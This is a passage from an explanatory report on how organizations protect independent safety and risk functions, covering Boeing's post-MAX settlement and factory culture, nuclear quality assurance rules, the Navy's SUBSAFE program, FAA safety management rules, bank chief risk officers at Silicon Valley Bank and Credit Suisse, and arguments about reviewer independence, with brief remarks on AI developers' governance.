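In its own safety assessments between 2021 and 2023, Boeing several times identified a risk that this out-of-sequence work could lead it to deliver an unairworthy plane. The Department of Justice's *Non-Prosecution Agreement* (2025) includes prosecutors' conclusion, which Boeing did not adopt, that senior executives nevertheless prioritized moving aircraft through the factory over reducing such work. If the prosecutors are right, Boeing's safety process found the hazard, but the company did not provide the time to deal with it. A worker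 who had to fit a missed part into a nearly finished plane would have learned more about Boeing's priorities from that task than from its safety policy.

In May 2024 the Justice Department decided that Boeing had breached the 2021 agreement. A judge rejected a proposed guilty plea that December, and the two sides signed a non-prosecution agreement in May 2025. Boeing agreed to pay another $243.6 million penalty, give the families $444.5 million more, and invest at least $455 million in compliance, quality and safety. It must show proof of this investment at least twice a year. The judge dismissed the criminal charge in November 2025, and an appeals court rejected the families' challenges in 2026, according to the Department of Justice's *United States v. The Boeing Company*.

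When prosecutors first outlined the deal with Boeing, Radical Compliance's *Boeing Settlement Prepares for Landing* asked whether the $455 million would be new money. The final text only partly answers this. It counts spending from July 24, 2024, ten months before the signing, until the end of a two-year term. If the term began at the signing, this comes to about $160 million a year. But the text sets no baseline, so if Boeing had already planned to spend that much on the programs it covers, the requirement would not add anything.

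### Boeing in 2026

By 2026 regulators trusted Boeing more than they had in 2024. In September 2025 the FAA began to let the company issue airworthiness certificates for some new aircraft, in alternate weeks with the agency's own inspectors. In July 2026, after eight months of data, the FAA announced that Boeing could issue them for all 737 MAX and 787 planes (FAA, 2026). *FAA Allows Boeing To Resume New Aircraft Certifications* (Walsh, 2026) reports that Boeing's staff and the FAA's inspectors had reached comparable findings. That similarity is good evidence about finished aircraft, but it does not show whether employees now believe what managers tell them about safety. The FAA will continue to monitor Boeing's safety culture.

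Meanwhile, Boeing was increasing 737 MAX production. The FAA had capped it at 38 planes a month, and by June 2026 the company was testing a rate of 47. CAPA's *Boeing testing production rate of 47 aircraft per month* described Boeing's chief executive, Kelly Ortberg, as cautious about going to 52. In September, Airways' *Wing Output Slows Boeing's Bid to Stabilize 737 MAX* reported that output was taking longer to settle at 47 because wing production had fallen behind. *Boeing clears key regulatory hurdle* (Johnsson and Ostrower, 2026) reported that a new assembly line in Everett, Washington, was added to Boeing's production certificate in November, but that the company still had to complete an FAA audit before delivering planes from it.

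Boeing's leaders have also tried to change what employees believe. In early 2025 Ortberg had a working group write five new company values, including "safety and quality" and "trust," and said that changing the culture "starts with each of us." In *What's wrong with Boeing's approach to culture change*, Hopkins (2025) considers this misdirected because it asks employees to change while leaving the structure around them unchanged.

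Hopkins instead proposes that every written concern go automatically to the employee's supervisor, a more senior manager and a corporate safety center whose head reports to the chief executive. The supervisor would have to reply. The center would assess every report, and when a repair needed millions of dollars, its head would ask the chief executive for the money. Every three months, a panel at each site would pick the most useful report, and the employee who wrote it would get $1,000 or more. The proposal would address the employees' complaint that their reports disappear. Hopkins bases it on research into organizations that run hazardous technology with few accidents, but does not cite a trial of the whole system.

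Boeing's safety chief said in November 2026 that the company needs to stay close to factory workers so that it keeps hearing difficult safety information as output rises, according to Reuters' *Boeing to stay close to factory floor for tough safety information* (2026). Employees will probably judge this by whether Boeing pauses production when they report a problem.

### Spending for show

Spending on safety can also be for show. BP paid for its workshops at Texas City, and Boeing paid for safety training. Hopkins recalls walking down the stairs at a large company's headquarters with a bag in each hand when a manager offered to carry one so that he could hold the handrail. A company that enforces a handrail rule every day is acting on its words, but Hopkins thinks many large companies do this when they should be concentrating on more serious hazards.

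Employees can infer leaders' priorities from a safety budget only if a company that cared less about safety would be less likely to spend the money. Any company that signed Boeing's agreement would have to spend the $455 million, so the spending is weak evidence of the priorities of Boeing's leaders. It may still make the planes safer, because an inspector hired under a legal settlement can find as many defects as any other inspector.

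### Tight budgets

A safety budget can also shrink at a company whose leaders care a lot about safety. Suppose two companies each spend $100 million a year, including $5 million on safety. The first loses customers and cuts total spending by 20% but safety by only 5%. The second grows by 20% and raises safety spending by 5%.

| | Total spending | Safety spending | Safety's share |
|---|---|---|---|
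| Both companies before | $100 million | $5 million | 5.0% |
| Shrinking company after | $80 million | $4.75 million | 5.9% |
| Growing company after | $120 million | $5.25 million | 4.4% |

A shrinking company can spend less on safety than before and still protect it more than its other activities. Boeing restricted hiring and travel in September 2026, according to *Boeing tightens its belt as crucial SPEEA contract vote looms* (Johnsson, 2026). This alone does not show that safety became less important there. It would be more worrying if Boeing left inspection jobs vacant while making exceptions for production jobs. NASA's Goddard center did badly by the same test in 2025, since it lost a larger share of its safety staff than of its staff as a whole.

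If a shrinking company has fewer inspectors but as many pipes as before, the remaining staff will inspect fewer pipes or inspect them less carefully, even if its leaders mean well. The leaders can keep their promise about safety by also reducing the hazardous work, for example by closing one unit. Otherwise, they can make a smaller promise and say which inspections will wait. Employees may not like that answer, but they will not learn from it to ignore the next safety message.

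### Comparing promises with resources

A promise of a specific amount, such as OpenAI's 2023 pledge of computing power for safety research, is easier to check than a general promise to put safety first. But even a vague promise can be checked against staffing, time, spending and delays. Boeing's record shows what to look for in each of these areas.

| Resource | What to check | Boeing's record |
|---|---|---|
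| Staff | Filled posts, and how experienced the people in them are | The expert panel found enough certification staff, but experienced people were leaving and Boeing was not replacing them |
| Time | Whether work waits while someone fixes a known problem | Prosecutors concluded that executives put moving aircraft ahead of reducing out-of-sequence work |
| Money | Spending beyond the earlier level and beyond what the law requires | At least $455 million, which a legal agreement requires without setting a baseline |
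| Pay | The share of bonuses that depends on safety | About 4% of the annual award in 2022 |
| Delayed releases | Delays that leaders chose for safety reasons | The FAA imposed the production cap, and wing shortages slowed output in 2026; Ortberg's caution about 52 a month was closer to a choice |

Delays are probably the most informative of these, because they cost revenue and employees see them happen. The reason for each delay matters, since a missing part would delay a product at any company. If there are no delays, that is also hard to interpret, because the safety staff may have found nothing serious or may have stopped asking for delays.

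It therefore helps to record how long each requested delay would last and whether managers granted it. Suppose a company's safety staff ask for 12 delays in a year, and managers grant 9 that take one day each but refuse 3 that would have taken two weeks each. The managers granted 75% of the requests, but only 9 of the 51 days requested, or 18%. Employees who worked on the three releases would know about the refusals, even if the annual report mentioned only the nine delays that were granted.

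## What do nuclear, naval, aviation and banking rules require?

A company that gives its safety staff independence can usually take it back in the next reorganization. But US rules require nuclear plants, Navy submarines, airlines and large banks to have people who check line management's work. The rules protect those people in very different ways.

### Quality assurance at nuclear plants

Companies that run US nuclear plants have to follow Appendix B, a set of 18 criteria that dates from 1970. It covers quality assurance, which here means checking that people have correctly designed, built, operated and repaired the equipment that keeps a reactor safe. Criterion I deals with the organization that does the checking. The text in eCFR's *Domestic Licensing of Production and Utilization Facilities* imposes four main duties:

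- The company must set out in writing the authority and duties of everyone whose work affects safety equipment.
- Quality assurance staff must have enough authority and "organizational freedom" to identify problems, propose solutions and verify that somebody carried them out.
- They must report to a level of management that gives them this freedom, including "sufficient independence from cost and schedule when opposed to safety considerations."
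- Whoever is responsible for quality assurance at a site must have direct access to the levels of management needed to do the job, whatever the organization chart looks like.

Under the third duty, the company must not make an inspector report to a manager whose schedule would suffer if the inspector rejected a bad repair. The inspector can still consider costs, for example by agreeing to the cheaper of two sound repairs.

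The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) enforces the rule. The Code of Federal Regulations (2016) makes the quality assurance program a condition of every operating license, so a company that neglects the program violates its license, and the NRC can fine it or order the reactor to shut down. Operators also need the NRC's approval before they reduce a commitment in the program, which makes it harder to weaken quality assurance quietly.

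Criterion I lets the company choose its structure. It does not specify who appoints the head of quality assurance, who sets that person's pay or how much funding the staff get. When a company delegates much of the work, NRC's *Checklist for Evaluating Acceptance of Quality Assurance Elements* calls for the company to state its criteria for deciding how many people to assign. But a company with good criteria and a tight budget could still assign too few.

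The power to stop work is also limited. Another of the 18 criteria covers hold points but lets the company decide where to put most of them.

In March 2002 workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that leaking boric acid had eaten through about six inches of steel in the lid of the reactor vessel, leaving only a thin stainless steel liner to hold in the coolant. The NRC had wanted the plant to shut down for an inspection by the end of 2001 but had agreed to wait until February. The plant's owner, FirstEnergy, concluded that its managers had focused on production and that its quality assurance staff had failed to catch the problem over several years. Criterion I, which was in force the whole time, required the company to give these staff access to managers but could not make the staff demand a shutdown.

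In July 2026 the NRC proposed a voluntary alternative called Appendix T, as part of a 553-page revision of its reactor rules. Power Magazine's *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul* reports that the alternative would base the quality requirements for each part on its importance to safety. NRC chairman Ho Nieh expected the commission to consider a final version around the end of 2026 or early in 2027. The proposal would also end NRC oversight of some suppliers, according to Nuclear News' *A closer look at the NRC’s reactor licensing revamp* (2026). The companies' own inspectors would then do more of the checking, so their independence would matter more.

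Criterion I is meant for cases in which safety, quality and economics conflict. The Nuclear Energy Institute (2026), which represents the industry, says the three are not mutually exclusive and has argued for an approach that integrates them. They are often compatible, since a badly welded pipe is expensive to replace, but a company that considers them fully compatible may see little reason to protect its inspectors from budget pressure.

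### SUBSAFE

On April 10, 1963, the submarine USS Thresher sank during deep-diving tests off Cape Cod, killing all 129 people aboard. NAVSEA, the Navy command that builds and maintains ships, believes that a seawater pipe probably failed and flooded the engine room. According to the U.S. Navy's history of the accident, the crew had no quick way to close all the systems open to the sea, and ice could form in the pipes that blew air into the ballast tanks, which would have kept the submarine from surfacing. Thresher could dive almost twice as deep as earlier submarines, and researchers writing for the U.S. Naval Institute argue that quality assurance had not improved fast enough to match.

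The Navy created its Submarine Safety Program, SUBSAFE, that June. The program is meant only to keep water out of the submarine and to make sure it can surface if water gets in. It does not cover the reactor, weapons or navigation.

SUBSAFE divides authority among three parties, according to slides by Eccles, a former chief engineer of NAVSEA. The program manager is responsible for a class of submarines, including its cost and schedule. An independent technical authority sets the engineering requirements, and an independent safety and quality assurance authority checks whether the shipyard has met them. A submarine gets its certificate only if all three are satisfied.

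Suppose a shipyard discovers, three weeks before a submarine's sea trials, that a valve is weaker than the design requires. The program manager cannot decide alone to accept it. The technical authority works out which options are safe, such as replacing the valve, reinforcing it or restricting how deep the submarine may dive. The program manager may then choose the cheapest or fastest of these options. Afterward the safety authority checks the records of the repair. The program manager keeps control of cost and schedule but does not decide which options are safe. The Columbia board later wanted the same separation at NASA.

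The safety authority relies on two types of audit. Certification audits examine a single submarine before its sea trials and before it enters unrestricted service. Functional audits examine a shipyard or other facility, including its policies and everyday practices. Schaffer writes in *U.S. Navy's Submarine Safety Culture* that these audits are in addition to checks by the shipyard and by local government inspectors. The auditors want "objective quality evidence," meaning records such as test results and material certificates, and do not accept a foreman's assurance that a weld is good.

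Certification can also lapse. Any later work on a certified part must go through the same controls, and crews and shipyards must keep inspecting critical parts on schedule. According to Thresher Base's *SUBSAFE Program*, a submarine needs its SUBSAFE status to submerge. The Navy has accepted losing the use of a submarine under this rule. In early 2017, the attack submarine USS Boise lost its certification to dive because the shipyards had no room to overhaul it on time, and it then spent years waiting in port.

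In *U.S. Navy's Submarine Safety Culture*, Rear Admiral Duryea said the Navy invests so much in verification partly because of cost and schedule pressure and partly because "an honest mistake can kill you just as dead as malpractice." Everyone from new workers to three-star admirals has to take SUBSAFE training each year and pass a test.

### Has SUBSAFE worked?

From 1915 to 1963 the Navy lost 16 submarines outside combat, or about one every three years. Since then it has lost one, USS Scorpion, which had not been certified under SUBSAFE and sank in May 1968 with 99 men aboard.

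Submarines had already become much safer by 1963, so comparing SUBSAFE's record with the earlier loss rate exaggerates the program's benefit. At that rate, the Navy would have lost about 21 submarines between 1963 and 2026. But between the end of the Second World War and Thresher's sinking, it lost only two others, one after battery explosions and the other in a collision. SUBSAFE addresses neither cause directly. If Thresher is the only relevant loss, the rate for those 18 years would produce about 3.5 losses over the next 63, with about a 3% chance of none.

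That is still fairly strong, though not decisive, evidence that flooding became less likely. The calculation starts from a period that ended with a disaster, which probably makes the earlier rate look too high. The Navy also changed designs, training and materials after 1963, and some of those changes might have happened without separate authorities. But few other organizations have a safety record this long under one set of rules, and SUBSAFE is probably the best example of independence working for decades.

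In testimony to Congress in 2003, reproduced by SpaceRef, Rear Admiral Paul Sullivan described a mid-1980s review of SUBSAFE that found complacency "fostered by past success" and people who had begun to treat standards as goals. The Challenger accident made the review more urgent. SUBSAFE had drifted in the way Rasmussen described, but the Navy had people whose job included looking for that drift, and it tightened the program before losing another submarine.

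The audits have also missed fraud. For more than 30 years, a metallurgist at a foundry in Tacoma, Washington, falsified strength tests on steel castings for Navy submarines. The foundry's owner, Bradken, discovered this in 2017, and the metallurgist pleaded guilty in 2021. No hull failed, but the Navy had to pay for extra checks. An auditor who only checks that a test certificate exists won't catch a falsified result unless someone repeats the test.

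NASA had studied SUBSAFE before the Columbia accident. Its interim report, dated December 20, 2002 (27 days before Columbia's launch), identified the program's main strengths, including few waivers, a central technical authority and a separate organization that verified compliance independently of program managers (NASA, 2002).

SUBSAFE has no outside regulator. All three authorities belong to the Navy, so a senior enough officer could in principle weaken any of them. The arrangement also benefits from having a single customer, the Navy, which owns the submarines, employs the crews and has no competitors. A company that kept a product off the market for several years, as the Navy kept Boise from diving, might go bankrupt.

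### The accountable executive in aviation

US aviation rules do not try to separate safety from money. They make the person who controls the money responsible for safety.

The FAA first applied Part 5 of the federal aviation regulations to airlines in 2015. A 2024 revision added charter operators and many aircraft manufacturers, most of which have until May 2027 to comply. Part 5, published in the eCFR as *Safety Management Systems*, requires each company to identify an accountable executive who has final authority over its operations, controls their budget and staffing, and keeps ultimate responsibility for their safety. The executive must also sign the company's safety policy, which must include a clear statement about providing the necessary resources.

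The accountable executive must then designate "sufficient management personnel" to run the safety management system. These managers help identify hazards, monitor whether precautions are working, and regularly report to the executive on how the system is performing and what needs to improve.

An accountable executive controls the budget, so one who refuses to pay for a repair cannot blame someone else for the decision. A chief executive also cannot hand responsibility for safety to a vice president who has no budget. At Texas City, by contrast, the people who knew most about the refinery's condition could not approve the spending it needed.

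This arrangement also gives one executive a conflict of interest, because the person who hears about a cracked part has also promised investors a profit. Part 5 requires the safety managers to report to this executive, but it does not protect their budget, limit who can dismiss them, or give them a route to the board if the executive ignores them.

Part 5 also requires the company to decide which levels of management may accept a safety risk, but does not specify the levels. At the oil company where a waiver for a missing flare led to a fire, the local unit's manager had this authority. A rule like Part 5 would have required the company to write down the manager's authority, but would not have stopped the company from granting it.

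Other provisions partly make up for these gaps. Employees must have a confidential way to report hazards without fear of reprisal. A manufacturer that both designs and builds an aircraft must send the FAA a summary of these reports every six months. The FAA therefore gets some information even if the accountable executive takes no interest in it, although the company still writes the summary.

Airlines must have a director of safety, alongside the managers who run flying and maintenance. The rules in the eCFR require these managers to have suitable training and experience, and the airline's manual must state their authority. If one of these posts becomes vacant, the airline has ten days to tell the FAA.

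For scheduled domestic flights, the captain and a ground dispatcher share responsibility for releasing the flight, and either can refuse. Both work in operations, so this authority to stop a flight belongs to line management. No flight needs the safety department's approval. Sah and Stiglitz's analysis favors requiring two reviewers to both approve, as happens here, when a wrong approval is much worse than a wrong refusal.

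The international minimum for aviation is Annex 19, a standard set by the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a United Nations agency. Airlines and other providers must identify an accountable executive and appoint a safety manager, and ICAO's guidance favors giving the manager direct access to the executive. ICAO audits governments but cannot fine an airline, so a safety manager's protection depends on how each country writes and enforces its own rules. Under US rules, a business with a single pilot who does everything does not have to designate safety managers, because the pilot would be reporting to themselves.

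### Chief risk officers and internal auditors at banks

A bank's risk staff look for loans and trades that could bankrupt it. After the 2008 financial crisis, the Federal Reserve, which supervises bank holding companies, wrote rules for these staff. The rule on chief risk officers took effect for the largest companies in 2015 and, since a 2019 revision, has applied to those with at least $100 billion in assets.

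Each company must appoint a chief risk officer with experience managing risk at large, complex financial firms. This officer reports directly to both the chief executive and the board's risk committee, which an independent director must chair. The officer oversees the setting of risk limits across the company, monitors whether its businesses stay within them, and reports weaknesses and emerging risks to the committee.

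The second reporting line gives directors a source of information that the chief executive does not control. It also creates the matrix structure that Monteiro and colleagues studied, in which one boss usually becomes more important than the other. The rule's only requirement for the officer's pay is that it be consistent with an objective assessment of risk. If the chief executive picks the officer and sets their bonus, the reporting line to the committee may become the weaker one.

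The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) also addressed this problem, in its 2014 guidelines for large national banks. Under these, the board or its risk committee approves the chief risk executive's hiring, removal and pay. If a bank falls short of the guidelines, the OCC can order it to produce a plan to meet them. Neither set of rules gives the head of risk a fixed budget or a general right to veto a trade.

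Internal auditors' budgets are better protected. Under the Institute of Internal Auditors' *Global Internal Audit Standards*, which took effect in January 2025, the board should approve the audit function's budget, staffing plan and program of work, and authorize the appointment and removal of the head of audit. The standards apply to internal auditors in every industry, not just banking.

The internal audit standards are professional rules, not laws, and they bind auditors more than directors. If a board declines to approve the audit budget, the head of audit must document the disagreement but cannot force the board to approve the budget. Bank regulators can add pressure because they examine internal audit themselves and can require a bank to strengthen it.

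### Silicon Valley Bank

Silicon Valley Bank served technology start-ups and their investors. It grew quickly, and in 2021 its parent company passed the $100 billion threshold and became subject to the chief risk officer rule. Under the version in force before 2019, which had a $50 billion threshold, the company would have been covered several years earlier.

The bank's chief risk officer, Laura Izurieta, stepped down in April 2022, and the bank did not name a successor until late December. For about eight months, the bank, which had more than $200 billion in assets, had nobody in the post through which its risk staff were supposed to reach the board.

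Those months were unusually dangerous because the bank had put much of its customers' money into long-term bonds, which lose value when interest rates rise, and rates were rising rapidly. The bank had repeatedly exceeded its own limits on this risk. In April 2022 it changed its assumption about how long customers would keep their deposits at the bank, which lowered the calculated risk without changing the bonds it held. It also gave up hedges that would have protected it against further rate increases.

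On March 8, 2023, the bank announced that it had lost $1.8 billion selling bonds. Customers withdrew $42 billion the next day, and regulators closed the bank on March 10.

In a review of its supervision of the bank, published that April, the Federal Reserve blamed the bank's board and managers for failing to manage their risks, and its own supervisors for acting too slowly. Senior executives' bonuses had depended on short-term earnings and returns to shareholders, with no measure of risk. In May 2022, supervisors had found serious weaknesses in the board's oversight, risk management and internal audit, all of which should have challenged the bank's managers.

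The vacancy probably did not cause the collapse by itself. The bank had bought most of the bonds while it still had a chief risk officer, and supervisors had been warning the board. A capable successor in May 2022 might have objected to dropping the hedges, but would have faced executives whose bonuses depended on earnings. Statistical studies of many banks are better evidence of how much chief risk officers matter than a single failure is.

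The case exposes a gap in the rule, which requires a bank to appoint a chief risk officer but sets no deadline for replacing one. A regulator could require the bank to name an interim officer immediately and explain any vacancy longer than, say, 60 days. It could also bar the bank from loosening its risk limits or models in the meantime, which would give the chief executive a reason to fill the post quickly.

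### Credit Suisse and Archegos

Credit Suisse had risk officers in place when it lost about $5.5 billion on a single client in 2021. The client, Archegos Capital Management, was a private firm that invested the fortune of the trader Bill Hwang. Archegos made large bets on a few companies' shares through swaps, contracts in which a bank pays the client any gains on the shares and the client pays the bank for any losses. The client also deposits money, called margin, in case it cannot pay for losses.

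By March 2021 Credit Suisse's positions for Archegos exceeded $20 billion, but the bank held little margin for such concentrated bets. When some of the shares fell that month, Archegos could not cover its losses. Credit Suisse lost more than 300 times the $17.5 million in revenue it had earned from Archegos in 2020.

In a July 2021 report for a committee of Credit Suisse's board, the law firm Paul, Weiss found no fraud. The bank's risk systems had shown the danger well in advance. In 2020 the bank's estimate of its potential exposure to Archegos reached hundreds of millions of dollars, against a limit of $20 million. Staff discussed the breaches but let them continue for months. They asked Archegos to accept margin requirements that would rise as its bets became riskier, but Archegos kept postponing the conversation.

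Two groups were supposed to restrain the business that dealt with hedge funds. A risk team inside the business managed margin and daily exposure, and a separate credit risk department set the limits. The report found that the bank had replaced experienced people who left with less experienced staff, who were less able to stand up to the traders. A senior member of the team inside the business had previously handled the Archegos relationship as a salesperson, and now had to ask for more margin from a client whose goodwill had been central to their old job.

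Credit Suisse therefore met many of the formal conditions for an independent risk function. It had a credit department outside the business, written limits and a chief risk officer among its top executives. But exceeding a limit had no automatic consequence, so each breach led to another discussion, which the business could draw out to its advantage. If the bank had banned new Archegos trades until the exposure fell below the limit, the traders would have had to argue for an exception, and delay would have cost them money.

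Regulators acted only after Credit Suisse's loss on Archegos. In July 2023 the Federal Reserve announced a $268.5 million fine over the bank's conduct with the firm. UBS, a rival, had already taken over Credit Suisse in an emergency rescue that March.

### Comparing the rules

SUBSAFE has the strongest stop authority, partly because it controls a single clear step: a submarine may not dive without a certificate. A bank's exposure to a client grows trade by trade, so there is no single step at which someone must sign off. A limit on exposure can serve the same purpose, but only if crossing it stops further trades.

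The budget is the least protected of the five items. Apart from the internal audit standards, these rules leave it to managers or to the organization's own arrangements. Regulators may hesitate to set it because the right amount depends on the plant, the airline or the bank. They could still require the board to approve the budget without having to estimate the right amount themselves. The FAA comes closest to another solution, which is to hold whoever controls the budget accountable for the result.

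| | Nuclear quality assurance | SUBSAFE | Airline safety managers | Bank chief risk officer | Internal audit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who appoints the head? | Company decides | The Navy | Accountable executive, within FAA rules on qualifications | Company decides; the board must approve at national banks under OCC guidelines | Board authorizes |
| Who controls the budget? | Company decides | The Navy | Accountable executive | Company decides | Board approves |
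| Who sets the head's pay? | Company decides | Government pay scales | Company decides | Company decides, but pay must allow objectivity; the board approves under OCC guidelines | Company decides, with advice from the board |
| Who must hear concerns? | The levels of management needed for the job | The other two authorities, before certification | Accountable executive | Chief executive and the board's risk committee | Board |
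| What can the function stop? | Work at hold points, and more if the company allows it | Certification, without which a submarine may not dive | Nothing; captains and dispatchers can stop flights | Nothing specific; oversees risk limits | Nothing |

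## Can a safety function be too independent?

Nuclear, naval and banking rules are all meant to stop managers from controlling the people who check their work. But separating the two groups also has drawbacks. Safety staff who spend little time at a plant may not understand it, and the plant's managers may come to treat safety as somebody else's job.

### The case against separation

Much of what people know about a hazardous plant never reaches a written report. Operators know which valve sticks and which alarm everyone ignores. A safety engineer who works beside them will hear about these things, but one at headquarters may see only the monthly figures. Managers can also keep information from safety staff on purpose. If safety staff have held up one project, the manager of the next has a reason to leave them out of early meetings, so they first see the design when it is expensive to change.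 The safety researcher David Woods warns in *How to design a safety organization* (2012) that managers who see safety staff as a threat may keep them busy "tabulating irrelevant counts."

A separate department can also weaken line managers' sense of responsibility. Admiral Frank Bowman, who ran the US Navy's nuclear propulsion program, made this argument to Congress in *Statement of Admiral F. L. "Skip" Bowman* (2003). He said that safety in the program was "mainstreamed" rather than assigned to "a segregated safety department" that tried to impose its oversight on everyone else. He considered it a worthwhile goal for any organization to need no specialists to remind managers to do what is right.

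Psychologists have studied a similar problem called social loafing, or making less effort on a shared task than on the same task alone. A second inspector should catch some defects the first one misses, but the gain shrinks if either checks less carefully. Cymek (2024), in *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort*, tested whether people check less carefully when someone else is also checking. In each of two experiments, people searched images for rare targets, with about 20 working alone and 40 working in pairs, one after the other. Neither inspector made less effort when the second could not see the first one's marks, but the second spent significantly less time searching when the marks were visible. In both experiments, the pairs still found more targets than people working alone.

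Other experiments gave worse results. Cymek describes one in which pairs monitoring an automated chemical plant at the same time made about as many checks in total as one person alone. These findings apply only loosely to a plant manager and a safety inspector, because their jobs differ, but they suggest that safety staff should reach their own view before reading the manager's conclusion.

Banks may have had this problem on a larger scale. In *The Hazards of Expert Control*, Pernell, Jung and Dobbin (2017) found that many banks appointed chief risk officers after regulators tried to limit risk-taking, and that the banks' holdings of new and complex derivatives then rose sharply. One of their explanations is that having a risk officer made other managers feel freer to take risks. The other is that the risk officers favored derivatives because, according to a press release from the American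 Sociological Association, they wanted to raise profits by shrinking the bank's safety margins. Only the first explanation counts against separation, because under the second the risk officers had adopted the goals of the people they were supposed to check.

Reviewers may also become too cautious if they aren't held responsible for delays. Suppose a delay costs a company $1 million and would prevent a possible accident costing $500 million. The company should delay if the chance of the accident is above 0.2%. A reviewer who would take the full blame for an accident, but feels only a tenth of the cost of a delay, would ask for a delay if the chance were above 0.02%. A project manager with the opposite incentives would agree to a delay only if the chance were above 2%. If the reviewer can only advise, an executive can allow for both biases, but a reviewer with a veto can impose the 0.02% standard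 on the whole company. This can even make the company less safe, for example if the delayed project would have replaced an old relief valve. Needless delays also reduce support for the safety function, as they did in the MIT simulation of NASA's technical authority.

A company may also set up a separate safety office mainly for show, because regulators and investors can see the office more easily than its effect on decisions. Admiral Harold Gehman, who chaired the Columbia Accident Investigation Board, told senators in May 2003 that NASA's safety organization sat right beside the person making the decision but had nothing behind it (SpaceRef's *Transcript (Part 4)* (2003)). An office like this has too little independence and too few engineers, so moving it closer to the managers would not help.

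Too much independence is a distant problem for most AI developers, which have not documented even a nominal arrangement of this kind. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave the median developer 0% for having a dedicated executive risk officer. Only OpenAI and the South Korean company Naver scored above 25% for a board risk committee.

### Woods's four requirements

After the Columbia accident, Woods testified at a Senate hearing on October 29, 2003 (Senate Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation's *The Future of NASA* (2016)). Congressional staff reviewing NASA's reforms also asked him how to design a safety organization. He had no ready answer and began by asking why the job is so hard.

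Woods called the difficulty "cold water and an empty gun." Safety staff pour cold water on a project when they raise questions that stop its progress, and their gun is empty when its managers ask for help and they have little to offer that fits the budget and schedule. Suppose an inspector finds that a pump's seals are wearing out too quickly. The inspector may only be able to ask for a shutdown, which would halt production, but if the inspector can also lend two engineers and pay for a spare pump, the plant manager can fix the problem and keep operating.

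Managers tend to push aside safety staff who only pour cold water. After an accident the staff gain influence for a while, but memories fade and production pressure takes over again. Woods thought this had happened at NASA before both Challenger and Columbia. To avoid it, a safety organization has to meet four requirements:

- It must be independent enough to challenge what senior managers assume about risk.
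- It must be involved in selected everyday decisions, such as setting technical standards, granting waivers, reviewing readiness and deciding what counts as an anomaly.
- It must be informed about how people actually do the work and how the work is changing.
- It must be informative, which means using this knowledge to correct leaders' view of the risks and to direct money to weak points.

These requirements conflict. A safety engineer who helps grant a waiver becomes partly responsible for it and may find it harder to criticize later. One who keeps challenging managers may stop being invited to their meetings and so become less informed. Woods thought the best relationship an organization could hope for was "constructive tension."

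Woods expected senior managers to try to dominate the safety organization from time to time, and wanted it to have the means to resist. It should therefore receive its money directly, and someone outside the normal chain of command should choose its leaders and hold them accountable. This goes further than protecting safety staff from program managers, as the Columbia board wanted to do, because the threat may also come from headquarters. In a company, the board of directors would be the obvious choice for both tasks. Woods recognized that it is awkward to ask leaders to pay for a group whose role is to question their decisions.

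The safety organization also needs enough money to pay for improvements. Woods gives the example of training in responding to anomalies, which safety staff could start when they noticed weaknesses in how managers made decisions. Safety spending matters most when production pressure is rising, which is also when an organization can least afford it, so it helps if the safety team already has the money and does not have to ask for it then.

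Woods warned that a voice in top management can, by itself, leave safety staff "quite disconnected from operations." A head of safety who spends the week in executive meetings learns mostly what the other executives know. Direct access to the chief executive is much less useful if the head of safety hears about hazards only from line managers.

The four requirements come from reasoning about accidents and from other research on decision-making, not from a comparison of safety organizations. They also don't specify how much involvement is too much. A company could get a rough idea by counting how many serious hazards its safety staff found for themselves and how often their objections changed a decision. Finding few hazards would suggest that the staff are too far from the work, and rarely changing decisions would suggest that they have too little influence.

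### Safety as a shared resource

Woods compares safety to a fishery. Each fisher gains by catching more fish, but if they all do so, the stock collapses and they all lose their living. A plant's safety margin can disappear in the same way. Suppose ten departments share a plant, and each can save $100,000 a year by skipping a check. Each skipped check adds $300,000 a year in expected accident losses, which the ten departments share equally. A department that skips its check saves $100,000 and bears only $30,000 of the added loss. If all ten skip their checks, each saves $100,000 but bears $300,000 in expected losses.

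The political scientist Elinor Ostrom, who studied how people manage fisheries and irrigation water, found that overuse was not inevitable and that the usual solution, putting a higher authority in charge to give orders, did not work well. Shared resources did better under what she called polycentric governance, in which several authorities have overlapping powers and none can direct all the others. Local authorities know the water or the fish, and more distant ones see a larger area. Trust, shared norms and communication between them help the system work.

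On this view, a safety organization should be one of several overlapping authorities and connect people who know the work with people who see the whole organization. SUBSAFE comes close to this by dividing power among a program manager, a technical authority and a safety authority.

The comparison is limited because fishers can see their catches shrinking, while a plant that is losing its safety margin may run normally until the day of the accident. Fishers may also expect to depend on the same water for decades, while a plant manager may leave in three years. Both differences make self-restraint less likely in a plant than in a fishing village, which strengthens the case for an authority that can refuse.

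### When independent risk managers fail

A well-informed and independent reviewer can still fail if the people under review have too much to gain. *Financial Risk Management* (Landier, Sraer and Thesmar, 2009) shows this with a model of a trader and a risk manager.

The trader chooses between two investments with the same average return, one of which is riskier. Each investment makes money in one of two equally likely states of the world and loses money in the other. Before the trader chooses, he and the risk manager both see a signal that predicts the state correctly with probability θ, which is more than 50%. The trader earns a bonus of g₁ if the riskier investment succeeds or a smaller bonus of g₂ if the safer one does, and pays nothing for a loss.

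The risk manager then approves or rejects the trader's choice. Approval ties up capital that other investments could have used, and the risk manager learns this cost only after the trader has chosen. The risk manager also gains something from a success, and approves if the expected gain exceeds the cost. When the signal favors the safer investment, the trader proposes it if

θ × A₂ × g₂ > (1 − θ) × A₁ × g₁

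A₂ is the chance that the risk manager approves the safer investment, and A₁ is the chance for the riskier one.

Suppose the signal is right 70% of the time, and the trader's bonus is $100,000 for a safe success and $400,000 for a risky one. The risk manager gains $100,000 from either success, and the cost of capital is equally likely to be anything from zero to $100,000. The safer investment is worth an average of $70,000 to the risk manager, who approves it 70% of the time. The riskier one is worth $30,000 and is approved 30% of the time. The trader can expect 0.7 × 0.7 × $100,000, or $49,000, from the safer investment and 0.3 × 0.3 × $400,000, or $36,000, from the riskier one. Without a risk manager, the trader could expect $70,000 from the safer investment and $120,000 from the riskier one. The prospect of rejection is therefore enough to make the trader propose the safer investment.

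Small changes can reverse this:

| Change | Trader expects from safer investment | Trader expects from riskier investment |
|---|---|---|
| None | $49,000 | $36,000 |
| Bonus for a risky success rises to $600,000 | $49,000 | $54,000 |
| Risk manager gains $200,000 from a risky success | $49,000 | $72,000 |
| Signal is right only 60% of the time | $36,000 | $64,000 |

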